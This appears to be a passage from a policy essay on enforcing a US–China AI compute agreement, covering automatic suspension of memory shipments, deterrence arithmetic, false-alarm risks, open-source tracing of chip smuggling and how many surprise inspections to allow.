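Under automatic suspension, memory shipments would stop after a failed inspection unless both governments agreed to continue, so American officials would no longer have to decide whether to accuse Beijing. Suppose they have a 50% chance of detecting a breach and a 40% chance of acting on one they detect. Then p, the chance that a breach is both detected and acted on, is 20%. If automatic suspension raised the chance of action to 90%, p would be 45%. With three years of shipments left, that would deter a breach worth up to $6.75 billion instead of $3 billion. China's reports could also stop automatically if the promised memory didn't arrive.

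False alarms are the main weakness. If each monthly check had a 2% chance of failing by mistake, there would be a 22% chance of at least one wrongful suspension within a year and a 52% chance within three years. Suspending only the next shipment would make such mistakes less damaging, but it would also reduce the penalty for real cheating. An American government under pressure to keep scarce memory at home might welcome a failed check, so neither side should run the checks alone.

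A harsher penalty would increase F. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, recommend that the United States be ready to throttle trade with China to get a deal on slowing AI. They expect Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States could also throttle trade to punish a breach, which would hurt China much more than losing a memory quota. But China could respond by restricting rare earths, so Washington might hesitate to do this over a few thousand chips.

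#### Intelligence cross-checks

Ordinary intelligence gathering is the main defence against undeclared sites. Researchers can do some of this work from open sources. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. It covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer.

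Imported chips leave records when they cross a border, but an Ascend chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese military base leaves far fewer. Secret sources might fill the gap, but Washington often can't reveal them. In the missile disputes of the 1990s, its evidence was sometimes wrong or too vague to settle an argument. Chinese officials could dismiss an unsupported accusation, and American officials who expected that might not make one.

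#### Dispute procedures

Daley describes a joint secretariat that would compare chip records with inventories and ask for access when something didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. This would help with broken seals, missing chips and failed replies, which usually have innocent explanations.

The two sides would still have to agree on how many surprise visits to allow. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical analysis. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

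Suppose American intelligence had narrowed the location of a hidden data centre down to 20 buildings. Three visits would have a 15% chance of finding it and seven would have a 35% chance, provided the chips stayed where they were. Beijing would want fewer visits because each one might expose a site that had nothing to do with the agreement. If Beijing refused a visit, the secretariat could report it, but Washington would have to decide whether to treat the refusal as proof of cheating.
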